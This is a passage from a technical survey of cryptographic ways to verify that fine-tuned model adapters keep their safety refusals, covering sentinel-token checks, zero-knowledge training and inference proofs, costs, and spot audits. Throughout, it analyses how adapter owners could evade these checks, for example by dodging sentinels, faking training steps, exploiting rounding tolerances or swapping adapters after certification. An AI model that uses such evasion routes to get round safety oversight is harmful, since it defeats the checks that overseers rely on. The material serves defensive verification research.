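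Tags don't stop an owner from entering a harmless adapter at the start. The parties could hash the entered weights inside the protocol and compare the result with the published commitment, but hash functions involve many operations that are inefficient in MPC. A random check like the one for a fine-tuner's declared changes would be much more efficient.

For the small adapter above, the weights are (3, 0, 1, 2). The owner commits to these and to a random mask, say 50, and enters all five numbers into the protocol. Only after that, the parties draw public random numbers, say (10, 20, 30, 40). They multiply their shares of the weights by these numbers, add the mask and reveal the total, 140 + 50 = 190, which is 89 modulo 101. The owner then proves in zero knowledge that the committed numbers give the same total. If the owner had entered (3, 0, 1, 0) instead, the total would be 110, which is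 9 modulo 101, and the proof would fail. The mask prevents the evaluator from learning an equation about the weights.

The check only works together with protection against malicious parties, because without tags the owner could enter the wrong adapter and then correct the total by adding 80 to their share. Each check multiplies every adapter weight once. For the adapter with 64 matrices, this takes about 8.4 million multiplications per party, not counting the tags, which is far fewer than a single pass through the model. The proof about the commitment adds some work for the owner, but it covers only the adapter and one linear equation.

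Even a correct result convinces only the participants, because the owner and evaluator could have made it up together. A signed statement from the evaluator convinces only outsiders who trust the evaluator. The parties could instead use their shares to jointly generate a proof of the evaluation, which would convince outsiders without revealing the prompts or weights. They would have to do this work in addition to the MPC.

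The evaluator also can't start any of this without the agreement of the adapter's owner. Customers of AI services depend on their providers in a similar way. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, assessed 50 defences for these services and found no cryptographic or hardware protection that customers could adopt against a provider without the provider's cooperation.

### Hiding a known test among the prompts

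Hiding a test in the prompt may be a less compute-intensive way to catch a party that runs the wrong model. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that a provider who can't see the prompt can't see the test either.

The user inserts three *sentinel tokens* at random places in the prompt. The attention mask controls which tokens can influence each other, and a modified version separates the sentinels from the real text so they don't affect the reply. The provider runs the model under a private inference protocol and returns the scores for the next token at every position. The user then compares the scores at the sentinels with the correct ones, which they already have. The sentinels add about 3% to the length of a 100-token prompt.

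The comparison can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Pal and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of scores as the sum of their absolute differences. When the same model ran on the same tokens, rounding differences produced a distance of at most 10.9. One step of fine-tuning on one text produced a distance of at least 471 for a Llama model and 1,090 for a Qwen model, and storing the weights in 8 bits produced even larger distances. Pal and colleagues suggest a threshold of 15 to 20, which should also expose an owner who uses a different adapter.

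A cheat who leaves the sentinels alone will pass. If the provider skips one position at random in a 100-token prompt with three sentinels, the user notices only 3% of the time. In a safety test, the owner could tamper with only the last position, which usually determines the first word of the reply and so whether the model refuses. But the owner can't see which prompts are harmful, so they would have to tamper with all of them. Over 500 prompts with new random positions each time, the chance of never hitting a sentinel is about 1 in 2.6 million. An owner who tampers with only 50 prompts would escape detection 23% of the time, but most of the harmful replies would remain.

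This approach avoids much of the work of checking every operation, but the private inference protocol still has to keep the prompt secret from a provider who misbehaves. For one pass through Llama-2-7B, a variant that adds noise and uses SIGMA as that protocol was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method Pal and colleagues compared it with.

The method assumes a model with public weights, so that a trusted party can compute the correct sentinel scores. If the adapter is secret, its owner would have to supply the scores, with an inference proof for each sentinel sequence to show that the scores came from the committed weights. The owner would need to do this only once per adapter, and each sequence has only three tokens.

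However, the scores would reveal a good deal about the adapter. For a model of width 4,096, the scores at one position depend on 4,096 internal values. A collection of 1,000 sentinel sequences would give the evaluator at most about 12 million independent numbers, compared with 8.4 million weights in the adapter. The evaluator couldn't necessarily solve for the weights, because the numbers depend on them in a complicated way. A smaller collection would reveal less, but it would also make it easier for the owner to guess which sequence the evaluator had used.

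## Proving how an adapter was trained

Evaluations test a finished adapter, while a training proof covers how it was trained. A developer can use the proof to require precautions during training, such as mixing examples of refusals into the adapter owner's data. The owner proves that they followed the approved recipe without revealing their data or the finished weights.

The owner first commits to the training data, the starting adapter and the recipe. The recipe includes the rule for choosing examples, the number of steps and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The owner then proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for every step. In the forward pass, the model processes an example and computes its loss. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. The update moves each weight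 in the direction that lowers the loss.

### From one step to a whole run

In a simple example, a model has a single base weight, W = 3, and an adapter with B = 1 and A = 2, so the adapted weight is 3 + 1 × 2 = 5. The training example has input 1 and desired output 9, and the loss is half the squared error.

- *Forward pass*: the output is 5, so the error is 5 − 9 = −4 and the loss is 8.
- *Backward pass*: the gradient for the adapted weight is −4 × 1 = −4. The gradient for B is −4 × A = −8, and the gradient for A is −4 × B = −4.
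- *Update*: with a learning rate of 1/4, B becomes 1 + 2 = 3 and A becomes 2 + 1 = 3.

The adapted weight is now 3 + 3 × 3 = 12, and the loss has fallen to 4.5.

In a real model, these quantities are matrices. If G is the gradient for the adapted weights W′, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. Sumcheck can prove these products too. To find G for an early layer, the owner must carry the gradient back from the output through all the later layers. The proof must therefore include the base model's weights, even though training doesn't change them. The owner needs further lookups for the derivatives of softmax and the activation functions.

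Each step's proof refers to two commitments, one to the adapter before the update and one to the adapter after it. In the example, the first step goes from (1, 2) to (3, 3), so the second must start from the commitment to (3, 3). An owner who wants to end with a different adapter would have to prove at least one false step. Recursion can combine all the step proofs into one.

The adapter's starting weights also matter, because an owner who could choose them freely could start from a harmful adapter and take a few correct training steps that barely change it. The recipe can prevent this by requiring LoRA's usual start, with matrix B set to zero and matrix A drawn from a public random seed. A seed published after the owner commits to the data should also determine which examples each step uses. Otherwise, the owner could skip every example in which the model refuses a request.

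### The cost of proving every step

*VeriLoRA*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, proves complete steps of LoRA fine-tuning. It first circulated as zkLoRA and is unrelated to ZKLoRA, the system for trying out a secret adapter. Like the inference proofs, it relies on sumcheck and lookups. To keep the softmax tables small, it splits each exponent into five digits, looks up the exponential for each digit, and multiplies the results, as in e⁻³² = e⁻³⁰ × e⁻². Each digit then needs a table of only 65,536 entries.

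In *VeriLoRA*'s tests on one A100 graphics card, proving a training step on a single example took 122 seconds for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for an OPT model with 13 billion. The forward and backward passes took up almost all of this time. Checking the proof took 2 to 4 seconds. An ordinary step took 0.89 seconds for the 3-billion-parameter model, so proving was slower by a factor of about 140, although the paper reports a slowdown of about three orders of magnitude. Committing to the model's weights took another 3 to 9 minutes, but the prover needs to do this only once per base model.

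The total proving time grows with the number of steps multiplied by the number of examples in each step. The table shows how long one card would need at 122 seconds per example. The first row uses the 405 records from the smartphone experiment described in the introduction.

| Training run | Examples processed | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 405 records | 405 | 14 hours |
| Ten passes over 405 records | 4,050 | 5.7 days |
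| 10,000 steps with 64 examples each | 640,000 | 2.5 years |

A short personal run is therefore feasible on a data-centre card, but the longest run in the table is not. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call cryptographic verification prohibitive at the scale of modern language models and propose an audit framework, AFTUNE, for fine-tuning in the cloud. *VeriLoRA* uses just under 80 GB of memory at its peak, which is more than a phone has. The owner could run the prover on a rented server, but the prover needs the training data, so the owner would have to give the server the private records.

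*VeriLoRA* also takes the starting adapter and the examples for each step as given. It does not prove how the owner chose them.

### Committing to a manifest and quotas

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025, preprint) extends the proof to the choice of training examples. The trainer publishes a hash of a manifest that lists the data sources, their licences, the preprocessing code, the training settings and the sampling rule. Each training record goes into a hash tree, along with tags such as "medical" or "safety". At every step, the trainer proves that the examples came from this tree.

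In the public mode, a shared seed determines which records each step uses, so the verifier can recompute the selection. In the private mode, the trainer proves that the records are in the tree without revealing which ones, which adds about 6% to the proving time. The public mode is a poor fit for personal data because the hashes in the tree, as described, contain no random string, so a verifier could guess a short record, such as a film and its tag.

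The trainer also proves that the selection respects quotas, for example at most 600 medical records and 1,800 safety records in each pass over the data. These quotas are only upper limits, so a trainer who uses no safety records still complies. A developer who wants refusals in the training data would need a minimum, which a range proof could enforce just as easily.

The trainer also writes the tags, and the proof doesn't show that a record tagged "safety" contains a refusal. The developer could solve this by publishing its own set of refusals in a separate hash tree. The recipe would then require a fixed number of examples from that tree at each step.

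Akgül and colleagues report that proving each training step took 16.8 seconds for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for a rank-16 adapter, with texts of 2,048 tokens. They combined 10,000 step proofs in 8.7 minutes on four graphics cards. The final proof was 4.1 MB and took 0.18 seconds to check.

The step times are hard to believe. At the stated 64 examples per step, 16.8 seconds per step is about 0.26 seconds per example. *zkLLMPoT* estimates at least 41 seconds for a forward pass alone, on a quarter as many tokens, in models with just over a billion parameters. Akgül and colleagues don't name their base model, and their formula for the size of the proof leaves out the base model's own matrix products. The run length is also inconsistent, because one pass over 200,000 examples in groups of 64 takes 3,125 steps, not 10,000. Until someone reproduces these results, *VeriLoRA* is the better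 guide to how much computation the proofs need.

The rounding rule also leaves room for cheating. As written, the proof accepts an updated weight if it is within a tolerance of the correct value, and the default tolerance is at least 0.003. The optimizer in these tests, AdamW, usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate, which is commonly 0.0002 with LoRA. A cheating trainer could therefore move every weight about 15 times as far as an honest step would, in any direction. These errors can all point the same way, so over 1,000 steps they could move each weight by 3, far more than the size of a typical adapter weight. Akgül and colleagues argue that enforcing the tolerance at every step prevents abuse, but it doesn't stop the errors from adding up. A recipe defined exactly in whole-number arithmetic would not allow this.

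### Proving the outcome instead of the training

*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, proves only the loss of the finished weights, which avoids the computation needed to prove each training step. The proof contains no gradients, updates or training data, so the computation it requires does not depend on the number of steps.

The timings cover matrix products, attention, softmax, normalization and activation functions. For a 512-token text, the estimated proving time rises from 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Softmax accounts for 56% to 64% of the proving time in models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The time it takes depends on the length of the text and the number of attention heads, which helps explain why proving time grows more slowly than model size. The time needed to commit to the weights, however, grows in proportion to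 model size, at 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model.

An auditor can use such a proof to check that training achieved its purpose. *zkLLMPoT* cites an earlier study in which further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. But the proof can't enforce a training recipe, because an owner who trained on both film tags and harmful instructions could show the same improvement on film tags as one who trained only on the tags.

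### Checking only some of the steps

The owner could also commit to the adapter after every training step and then prove only a random selection of steps. *VeriLoRA* describes an earlier system, VeriML, that works this way for simple models. As with test prompts, the steps have to be selected after the owner has made the commitments.

At 122 seconds per step, proving 300 steps of a 10,000-step run with one example per step would take about 10 hours, compared with 14 days for the whole run. If the owner faked 100 of the 10,000 steps, the check would miss all of them only 5% of the time. This is a good defence against a training company that skips work to save money.

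An owner who wants a harmful adapter may need to fake only one training step. They could follow the recipe almost to the end, swap in a harmful adapter, and continue correctly from there. Checking 300 randomly chosen steps of a 10,000-step run would miss the swap 97% of the time.

A limit on how far the adapter can move in one step would rule out a sudden replacement. With the exact norm proof for low-rank adapters, the owner could prove with little computation that every step stays within this limit. The owner would then have to spread the harmful change over several false steps, but perhaps not many. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, safety collapsed after ten steps of training on harmful data. If ten of 10,000 steps were false, checking 300 would miss them all 74% of the time. Catching at least one 95% of the time would require checking about 2,600 steps, and proving those would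 still take almost four days.

Akgül and colleagues report that checking 10% of the steps in federated training caught tampering more than 99% of the time within two rounds. If the checks are independent, that detection rate requires at least 44 tampered steps. The same checks would catch a single tampered step only 10% of the time.

### What the proof says about private data

For a personal adapter, a complete training proof shows that the owner ran the approved recipe on the committed records, with the required refusals mixed in. It doesn't show that the records are really film tags or urgent messages. An owner who wants help with weapons could write harmful examples, commit to them and follow the recipe exactly.

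To prevent this, the proof would need to include a check on the data. One option is to run a classifier inside the proof on every record. The owner has to do this only once per record, even if training uses the record many times. Liao and colleagues needed 50 seconds to prove their smaller judge's score, and at that rate, checking 405 records would take 5.6 hours.

But the owner can try the classifier before committing and keep only the harmful records it misses. If it misses 12% of harmful records, an owner who writes 84 can expect about ten to pass. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5's refusals with no more examples than that.

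Some tasks permit a strict data format, which would be harder to exploit. Suppose each record may contain only a film from a public list and one of 50 permitted tags. The owner can prove that a record follows this format with two lookups, and such a record can't contain harmful instructions. A strict format wouldn't work for messages, which can contain any text. The messaging service could sign each message to show that it is genuine, but owners could still get harmful messages signed by sending them to themselves.

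The recipe could instead use differentially private training, which limits each record's influence by capping its contribution to an update and adding noise. *zkLLMPoT* cites a proof of such training that took 100 hours for a model with only 41,000 parameters. Differentially private training might reduce the effect of ten harmful records among thousands, but the owner could include more.

Even a perfect check for harmful content wouldn't be enough, because harmless training data can weaken refusals too.

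### Whether an approved recipe preserves refusals

Akgül and colleagues tested refusals after training with their system and found no significant difference from ordinary fine-tuning with the same settings. This suggests that the rounding itself didn't weaken refusals. They don't report a comparison with the model before fine-tuning, so the test doesn't show whether fine-tuning with these settings preserved refusals.

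The most promising training recipe may be that of Lu and colleagues, which cut harmful replies to 6% by constraining the model's final internal values on eight harmful requests. With a training proof, a developer could require this constraint even for a private adapter. But each training step would also have to process the eight requests. If each takes as long to prove as the training example, proving one pass over 405 records would take about five days instead of 14 hours.

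A 6% failure rate is still ten times the upper bound that a test of 500 prompts with no failures would give. The owner can also choose data to defeat the constraint, or run the recipe on many datasets and generate a proof only for the adapter that refuses least. The training proof would be valid in either case, so the developer would also need an evaluation proof for the same commitment.

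## What the proofs cost at language-model scale

Between 2024 and late 2026, the time needed to prove one token from a large model fell from about 0.4 seconds to about 0.01 seconds on a single data-centre graphics card. The older figure is for zkLLM. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. One pass can cover a finished reply, but *DiFR* repeats an extrapolation that assumes a separate pass for every token and therefore puts the proof of a 2,000-token reply at 18 days. Solberg reports that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM, which fits the other figures if zkLLM's pass covered about 2,048 tokens. At that length, 803 seconds is 0.39 seconds per token, or about 13 minutes for the whole reply.

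Other researchers have proved inference for smaller models. Qu and colleagues' zkGPT proved GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds, but Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues note in *DeepProve* (2026) that this covers only a single token. DeepProve proves every token of a reply, at about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Wang projects that NanoZK would take 14 minutes to prove one pass through GPT-2 if a graphics card proves the layers one after another, or 2 minutes with 12 cards.

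At least one company, Attestable, is also trying to sell such proofs. It launched in August 2026 with a limit of 16,000 tokens per text. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* (2026), Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results. Infobae reports that the company hasn't published its code.

The table gives the time per token where the published figures allow it. The VerInf figure comes from Anthropic's report on FlashProve.

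| System | Model and hardware | Time per token | Proof size | Time to check | Weights hidden? | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2-13B, A100 | 0.39 s | – | – | Yes | Peer-reviewed; per-token time calculated |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, CPU | Under 25 s | – | – | Yes | Peer-reviewed |
| NanoZK (2026) | GPT-2, graphics card | 14 min per pass | 83 KB | – | Yes | Peer-reviewed; time is a projection |
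| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 | 0.34 s | – | 1–3.7 s | Yes | Peer-reviewed |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3 | 0.70 s | – | 1–3.7 s | Yes | Peer-reviewed |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 51 s | – | – | – | Second-hand |
| Attestable (August 2026) | Undisclosed here, H100 | 0.013–0.019 s | – | – | Claimed | Self-reported |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, H100 | 0.009 s | 19 MB | 17 s | Yes | Self-reported |
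| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, RTX PRO 6000 | 0.023 s | 141 MB | 19 s | No | Self-reported, unreviewed |
| FlashProve-Next (November 2026) | Qwen3-0.6B, RTX 6000D | 450 s per proof | 8 MB | 0.01 s | Argument incomplete | Self-reported, unreviewed |

FlashProve is faster than Sable mostly because it was tested on a model that uses fewer parameters per token. FlashProve's model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token, while Sable's, Qwen2.5-32B, uses all 32 billion. Solberg finds that the two systems take about the same time per parameter used, although FlashProve also hides the weights.

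### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

In tests on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second on one H100 card with 24 processor cores. Each 1,024-token request has its own proof of about 19 MB. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, according to Help Net Security, and requires no graphics card.

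The 110 tokens per second is an average over batches of 24 requests. A full batch takes about 223 seconds, or 9.3 seconds per request. A request processed alone probably takes longer than 9.3 seconds because the prover still has to load the weights. That would explain why *Maverick*, the private-inference paper that shares the Llama model's name, reports 58.8 seconds for one request.

Before the first proof, the prover takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights. By Solberg's account, the commitment hides the weights for proofs of at most 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, the prover has to make a new commitment after about 16.5 million requests.

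Anthropic measured the proving time at 70 to 95 times the GPU time of vLLM, a standard program for running language models. Ticong reports that this compares proving with prompt processing, in which a model reads many tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues put prompt processing at three to five times the speed of generating tokens one by one. Proving would therefore take roughly 15 to 30 times as much GPU time as generation.

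FlashProve limits a prompt and its reply to 1,024 tokens together, which excludes long conversations and most written-out reasoning from a safety test. It also doesn't check random sampling, so the test can't show how often an adapter would produce a harmful reply at the phone's usual settings.

The default proof also checks only one token. Optionally checking every token did not measurably change the speed, but an auditor would have to set strict limits on how far a token's score may fall below that of the model's first choice. Otherwise an owner could replace "Sure" with the start of a refusal whenever the two had similar scores.

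### Sable

Solberg measured Sable on a single RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell card.

| Model | Texts | Time to prove | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | One of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Four of 4,096 tokens | 253 s | 65 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | One of 16,384 tokens | 398 s | 41 |
| Qwen3-32B | One of 4,096 tokens | 121.8 s | 34 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One of 4,096 tokens | 84.7 s | 48 |

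The second and third rows cover the same number of tokens, but the single long text takes 57% more time. Each token can attend to every earlier one, so the work for attention grows with the square of the text's length. Attention makes up about half of the total work at 16,384 tokens.

The last model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, yet its proof takes about 70% as long as the proof for the dense Qwen3-32B. On such models, FlashProve takes 6 to 11 times less time per parameter used.

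At public rental prices, the proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in Solberg's own engine for the integer model. This multiple isn't comparable to FlashProve's 70 to 95, because the two use different engines as the baseline.

Sable's proofs range from 111 to 500 MB, and checking one takes 19 to 56 seconds on a single processor core. Because the proofs are large and not zero-knowledge, Solberg intends the current version for auditors of open-weight models.

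### The accuracy of integer models

An evaluation proof applies to the integer model, so its value depends on how closely that model matches the one people use. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, was 8.3% higher. Solberg traces about a third of the difference to storing two of the inputs to attention in 8 bits.

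FlashProve's integer version of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of WikiText-2 texts and 9.4% in another. If tokens differed independently at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match completely about once in 1,100 attempts. None of the 192 floating-point replies in Anthropic's test matched completely, which is consistent with this estimate.

A different token doesn't necessarily make a reply worse. On two standard tests, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics, Sable's versions of both Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. But these tests don't measure refusals. A small rounding error could change whether "Sure" ranks above the first word of a refusal but barely change mathematics scores. The developer should run the same safety test on both versions of the model, or require the phone to use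 the integer version.

*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) compares the harm done by different kinds of rounding in nine language models. Rounding the values passed between layers did more damage than rounding the weights, and the lookup tables could do even more. In several large models, the main problem was the table for the inverse square root in normalization, and enlarging only that table restored nearly all of the lost performance.

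Using fewer bits or smaller tables also didn't reduce proving time in proportion, which limits the gain from coarse rounding. Reproducing floating-point arithmetic inside the proof isn't a practical alternative, because Yoon and colleagues find that it could make proving more than 1,200 times slower.

Yoon and colleagues use sample texts to fix the rounding scales in advance, because proof systems don't handle input-dependent scales well. An adapter can make some internal values larger than they were in the base model, and values outside the expected range would be cut off. The owner might therefore need to choose new scales for the adapted model and include them in the public statement. Sable avoids this by computing scales for internal values as the model runs.

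FlashProve-Next's random checks of the floating-point model haven't saved time so far. Song's proof for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 took 450 seconds. Lowering the tolerated share of wrong computation from just under half to a tenth increases the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6.

### The cost of one certificate

Suppose a developer requires a safety certificate based on 500 prompts, and each prompt and its reply together fill FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens. At 110 tokens per second, proving all 512,000 tokens takes 4,655 seconds, or about 1.3 hours, on one H100.

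A million personal adapters would therefore take about 1.3 million H100-hours, or 54 days on 1,000 cards. Solberg's prices imply about $2.50 per hour for the card used to test Sable. At that rate, one certificate would cost about $3.20, and a million would cost $3.2 million.

Phone models are much smaller than Llama 4 Maverick. If proving time were proportional to the number of parameters used per token, a 3-billion-parameter model would need about 14 minutes instead of Maverick's 1.3 hours. The saving would probably be smaller, since *zkLLMPoT*'s estimates fall more slowly than model size. FlashProve would first have to support dense models.

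On the other hand, the 1.3 hours leaves out several costs:

- *The judge.* If the replies stay secret, the owner also has to prove the judge's verdicts. Using the base model as the judge, on texts of about the same length, would roughly double the time. At the speed of the smaller judge that Liao and colleagues tested, 500 verdicts on texts of 256 tokens would take 6.9 hours.
- *Longer replies.* A model that reasons at length before answering can easily exceed 1,024 tokens. For 500 texts of 16,384 tokens, Sable would need about 55 hours with Qwen2.5-32B.
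- *More prompts.* Lowering the bound on the failure rate from 0.6% to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts and 7.7 hours.
- *A new commitment for each merged model.* For a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick, this adds another 39 minutes. At the same speed per parameter, a 3-billion-parameter model would need only about 18 seconds.

The estimate also assumes that each proof checks a complete reply. If each proof checked only one token, 500 replies of 100 tokens would require 50,000 proofs and about 129 hours.

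Checking the proofs also takes a surprising amount of work. The 500 proofs total 9.4 GB and take 2.9 hours to check on one processor thread. For a million adapters, the platform would have to receive 9.4 petabytes and spend 2.9 million processor-hours on checking, though it could divide that work among many machines.

Recursion could replace the 500 proofs with one short proof. The main difficulty is proving the hash computations that a verifier performs. Solberg reduced these from 17.8 million to 4.2 million for a 4,096-token proof and built a circuit that can prove part of each hash computation in 2.8 microseconds, so that part would take about 12 seconds per proof. Sable still lacks the other parts of the recursive system.

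### Separate commitments for the base and the adapter

If the base model and the adapter had separate commitments, owners could all use the same commitment for the base instead of making a new one for each merged model.

A hiding commitment like FlashProve's would be a poor choice for the shared base weights, because its limit of 16.5 million requests would cover only about 33,000 adapters at 500 requests per certificate. The base weights are public, so a plain hash tree like Sable's is enough, and it works for any number of proofs.

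The published measurements of FlashProve and Sable use one commitment for a complete model, without a separate adapter. *VeriLoRA* is closer to the design an evaluation would need. It commits to the base model once, and each training step it proves includes a forward pass through the adapted model. Proving a full step takes 122 seconds with a 3-billion-parameter model, so proving only the forward passes for 500 texts of the same length should take less than 17 hours on an A100. The developer would also need to add the judge and the rules for generating replies to the proof.

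A more modular prover might make adapters easier to add. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs from reusable operators that don't depend on a particular model architecture, so an adapter's few extra operations should fit without a new proof system.

### Proving without giving away the adapter

An owner who wants to keep an adapter on a phone would have to run the prover there too. FlashProve needs an 80 GB graphics card and 260 to 290 GB of ordinary memory, while Sable needs up to 188 GB of ordinary memory. Smaller models require less. Song produced a spot-check proof for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 on a desktop computer with a 16 GB graphics card and 25 GB of memory. That is still more than most phones have, and the models that phones run are often larger.

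The owner could rent a server, but a prover needs the adapter's weights, so anyone who controls the server could copy them. Gailly and colleagues spread DeepProve's work over several machines, which reduces the memory each one needs and raises the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute. This doesn't by itself hide the weights from those machines, because a machine that proves an adapted layer in the ordinary way needs that layer's adapter weights.

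The owner could keep the adapter secret by sending shares of A and B to two independent servers, as in a joint evaluation. The servers would use multiparty computation to run the prover and produce a single proof, which anyone could check as usual. Cryptographers call this a *collaborative zkSNARK*.

This method suits commitments like those in RoFL, because each server can commit to its own share of a weight and anyone can combine the results into a commitment to the weight itself. Hashes don't combine in this way, so the servers would have to compute them jointly, which is slow. The fastest current provers, FlashProve and Sable, both commit with hash trees, so they are difficult to split among servers.

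The servers also need shares of the model's intermediate values, which they could compute together from shares of the adapter and the prompts. At FuseFSS's speed for LLaMA-7B, running 512,000 tokens through the model this way would take about 20 hours and use about a petabyte of key material, not counting the proof.

The phone could instead run the model itself and send shares of the intermediate values, but there are too many of them. Sable commits to about 600 billion numbers for one 16,384-token text on Qwen2.5-32B. Scaling this down proportionally to a 3-billion-parameter model and a 1,024-token text gives about 3.5 billion numbers. At 4 bytes each, one share would be about 14 GB per prompt, or 7 TB for a 500-prompt test.

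A server with hardware attestation would be a cheaper compromise. The owner would send the adapter to a protected chip and trust it to keep the adapter secret. If the protection failed, someone could steal the adapter but couldn't make a false proof pass, because the verifier doesn't rely on the chip.

Closeness proofs avoid most of these problems because they don't run the model. For a rank-16 adapter on 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, the exact norm check needs about 134 million multiplications to compute its small matrices. A 3-billion-parameter model needs more than 20 times as many to process one token, and the certificate covers 512,000 tokens. The owner would also have to commit to 8.4 million adapter weights and prove that each is in range, so the multiplication count alone doesn't give the proving time. But the adapter is only about 17 MB at two bytes per weight, and a phone could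 plausibly produce the proof without sending any of the adapter to a server.

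## Substituted adapters, flawed proof systems and leaks

A certificate shows that an owner had compliant weights when they made the proof, but not that those weights produce later replies. Like the vendor in the Volkswagen comparison, an owner could certify an adapter that refuses weapons requests and then load one that helps with them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fraud called fairwashing, in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model but serves users a biased one.

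An inference proof ties a particular reply to the commitment. Song writes that FlashProve-Next proves that the prover has a record of intermediate values that fits the committed model, but not which processor computed what. That is enough for safety as long as somebody asks for the proof, because it doesn't matter which weights produced a reply if the committed adapter would have given the same one.

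### Who can ask for a proof

When a company runs the adapted model on its own server, South and colleagues' challenge scheme suits a customer who suspects that a cheaper model wrote a reply. It is poorly suited to catching harmful replies, because a customer who asked for a weapon design and got one has no reason to complain.

An outside auditor would therefore have to pick replies from the server's traffic and demand proofs for them. To stop the company from leaving out replies it doesn't want checked, the auditor could require it to publish a daily hash of all replies and give each customer a receipt showing that theirs is included. A company and a customer who cooperate could still leave that customer's replies out of the hash. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) discusses recomputing the replies as another approach, but the auditor would need the weights of the secret adapter to do this.

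In another arrangement, the server runs the base model and the user supplies the adapter. If the user uploads the adapter and the random string from its commitment, the operator can recompute the commitment and compare it with the certificate before loading the file. This requires no inference proof, but the operator sees the weights. If the user keeps the adapter and returns only its contribution to each layer, they must prove every contribution, and the returned values can reveal the adapter, as they do in ZKLoRA.

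The operator handles every request and can refuse to continue, so this check doesn't depend on a complaint. But if the base weights are public, a user with a large enough computer can avoid the check by running the same model at home.

On a phone that runs everything offline, nobody requests a proof. The phone's software could check the adapter against its certificate each time it loads, which should take well under a second for a 17 MB file. This would stop owners from loading an uncertified adapter by mistake, but an owner who can change the phone's software or copy the base model to a laptop can skip the check. A phone that runs only signed software makes this harder, but the developer then relies on the hardware instead of the proof.

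### How many replies to check

Where an auditor can demand proofs, it doesn't need one for every reply. If a share f of the replies came from the wrong adapter and the auditor checks k replies at random, it finds at least one wrong reply with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 2% of the replies are wrong, an auditor who checks 50 has a 64% chance of finding at least one wrong reply, and one who checks 150 has a 95% chance. The server must commit to its replies before it learns which ones the auditor will check.

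Spot checks work well against routine cheating but usually miss a single substituted reply. Song's prover takes about 103 times as long as running the model, so Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies, which roughly doubles the total computing time. With 1% of replies checked, an owner who substitutes one reply escapes detection 99% of the time, one who substitutes 100 escapes 37% of the time, and one who substitutes 459 escapes 1% of the time.

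Anchuri and colleagues argue that penalties can make up for a low detection rate. With a $1,000 fine and a 1% chance of detection, a provider would lose an average of $10 per substituted reply, far more than it would save by using a cheaper model. But someone who wants one set of weapon instructions might accept that risk.

An owner might also switch adapters only for harmful requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, 150 random checks have only a 1.5% chance of finding a reply from the substituted adapter. If the auditor is allowed to read the prompts, it would do better to run a classifier on them and check the replies to suspicious ones.

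### Checking a random path through the model

The same formula applies within a single reply, where f is the share of the computation that is wrong and k is the number of pieces checked. Anchuri and colleagues use spot checks of this kind to avoid the work of a full proof:

1. The provider publishes a hash-tree commitment to the weights. For each request, it runs the model and commits to all the intermediate values.
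2. The client picks one of the model's outputs at random. The provider reveals that output, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
3. The client recomputes the output from these numbers. It then picks one of the values that fed into it, checks that value in the same way, and continues back to the prompt.

Checking isolated values would catch less than checking a path, because similar models differ mainly in their later layers, which a path always passes through. When Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, the average difference in the values they checked rose from about 0.013 in the first block to 0.267 in the last. A path also ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change.

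On a desktop computer with one graphics card, committing to the intermediate values took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof for the same model took 388 seconds. The sampled proof was larger (about 3.4 MB compared with 183 KB) but took 12 milliseconds to check instead of 2.4 seconds.

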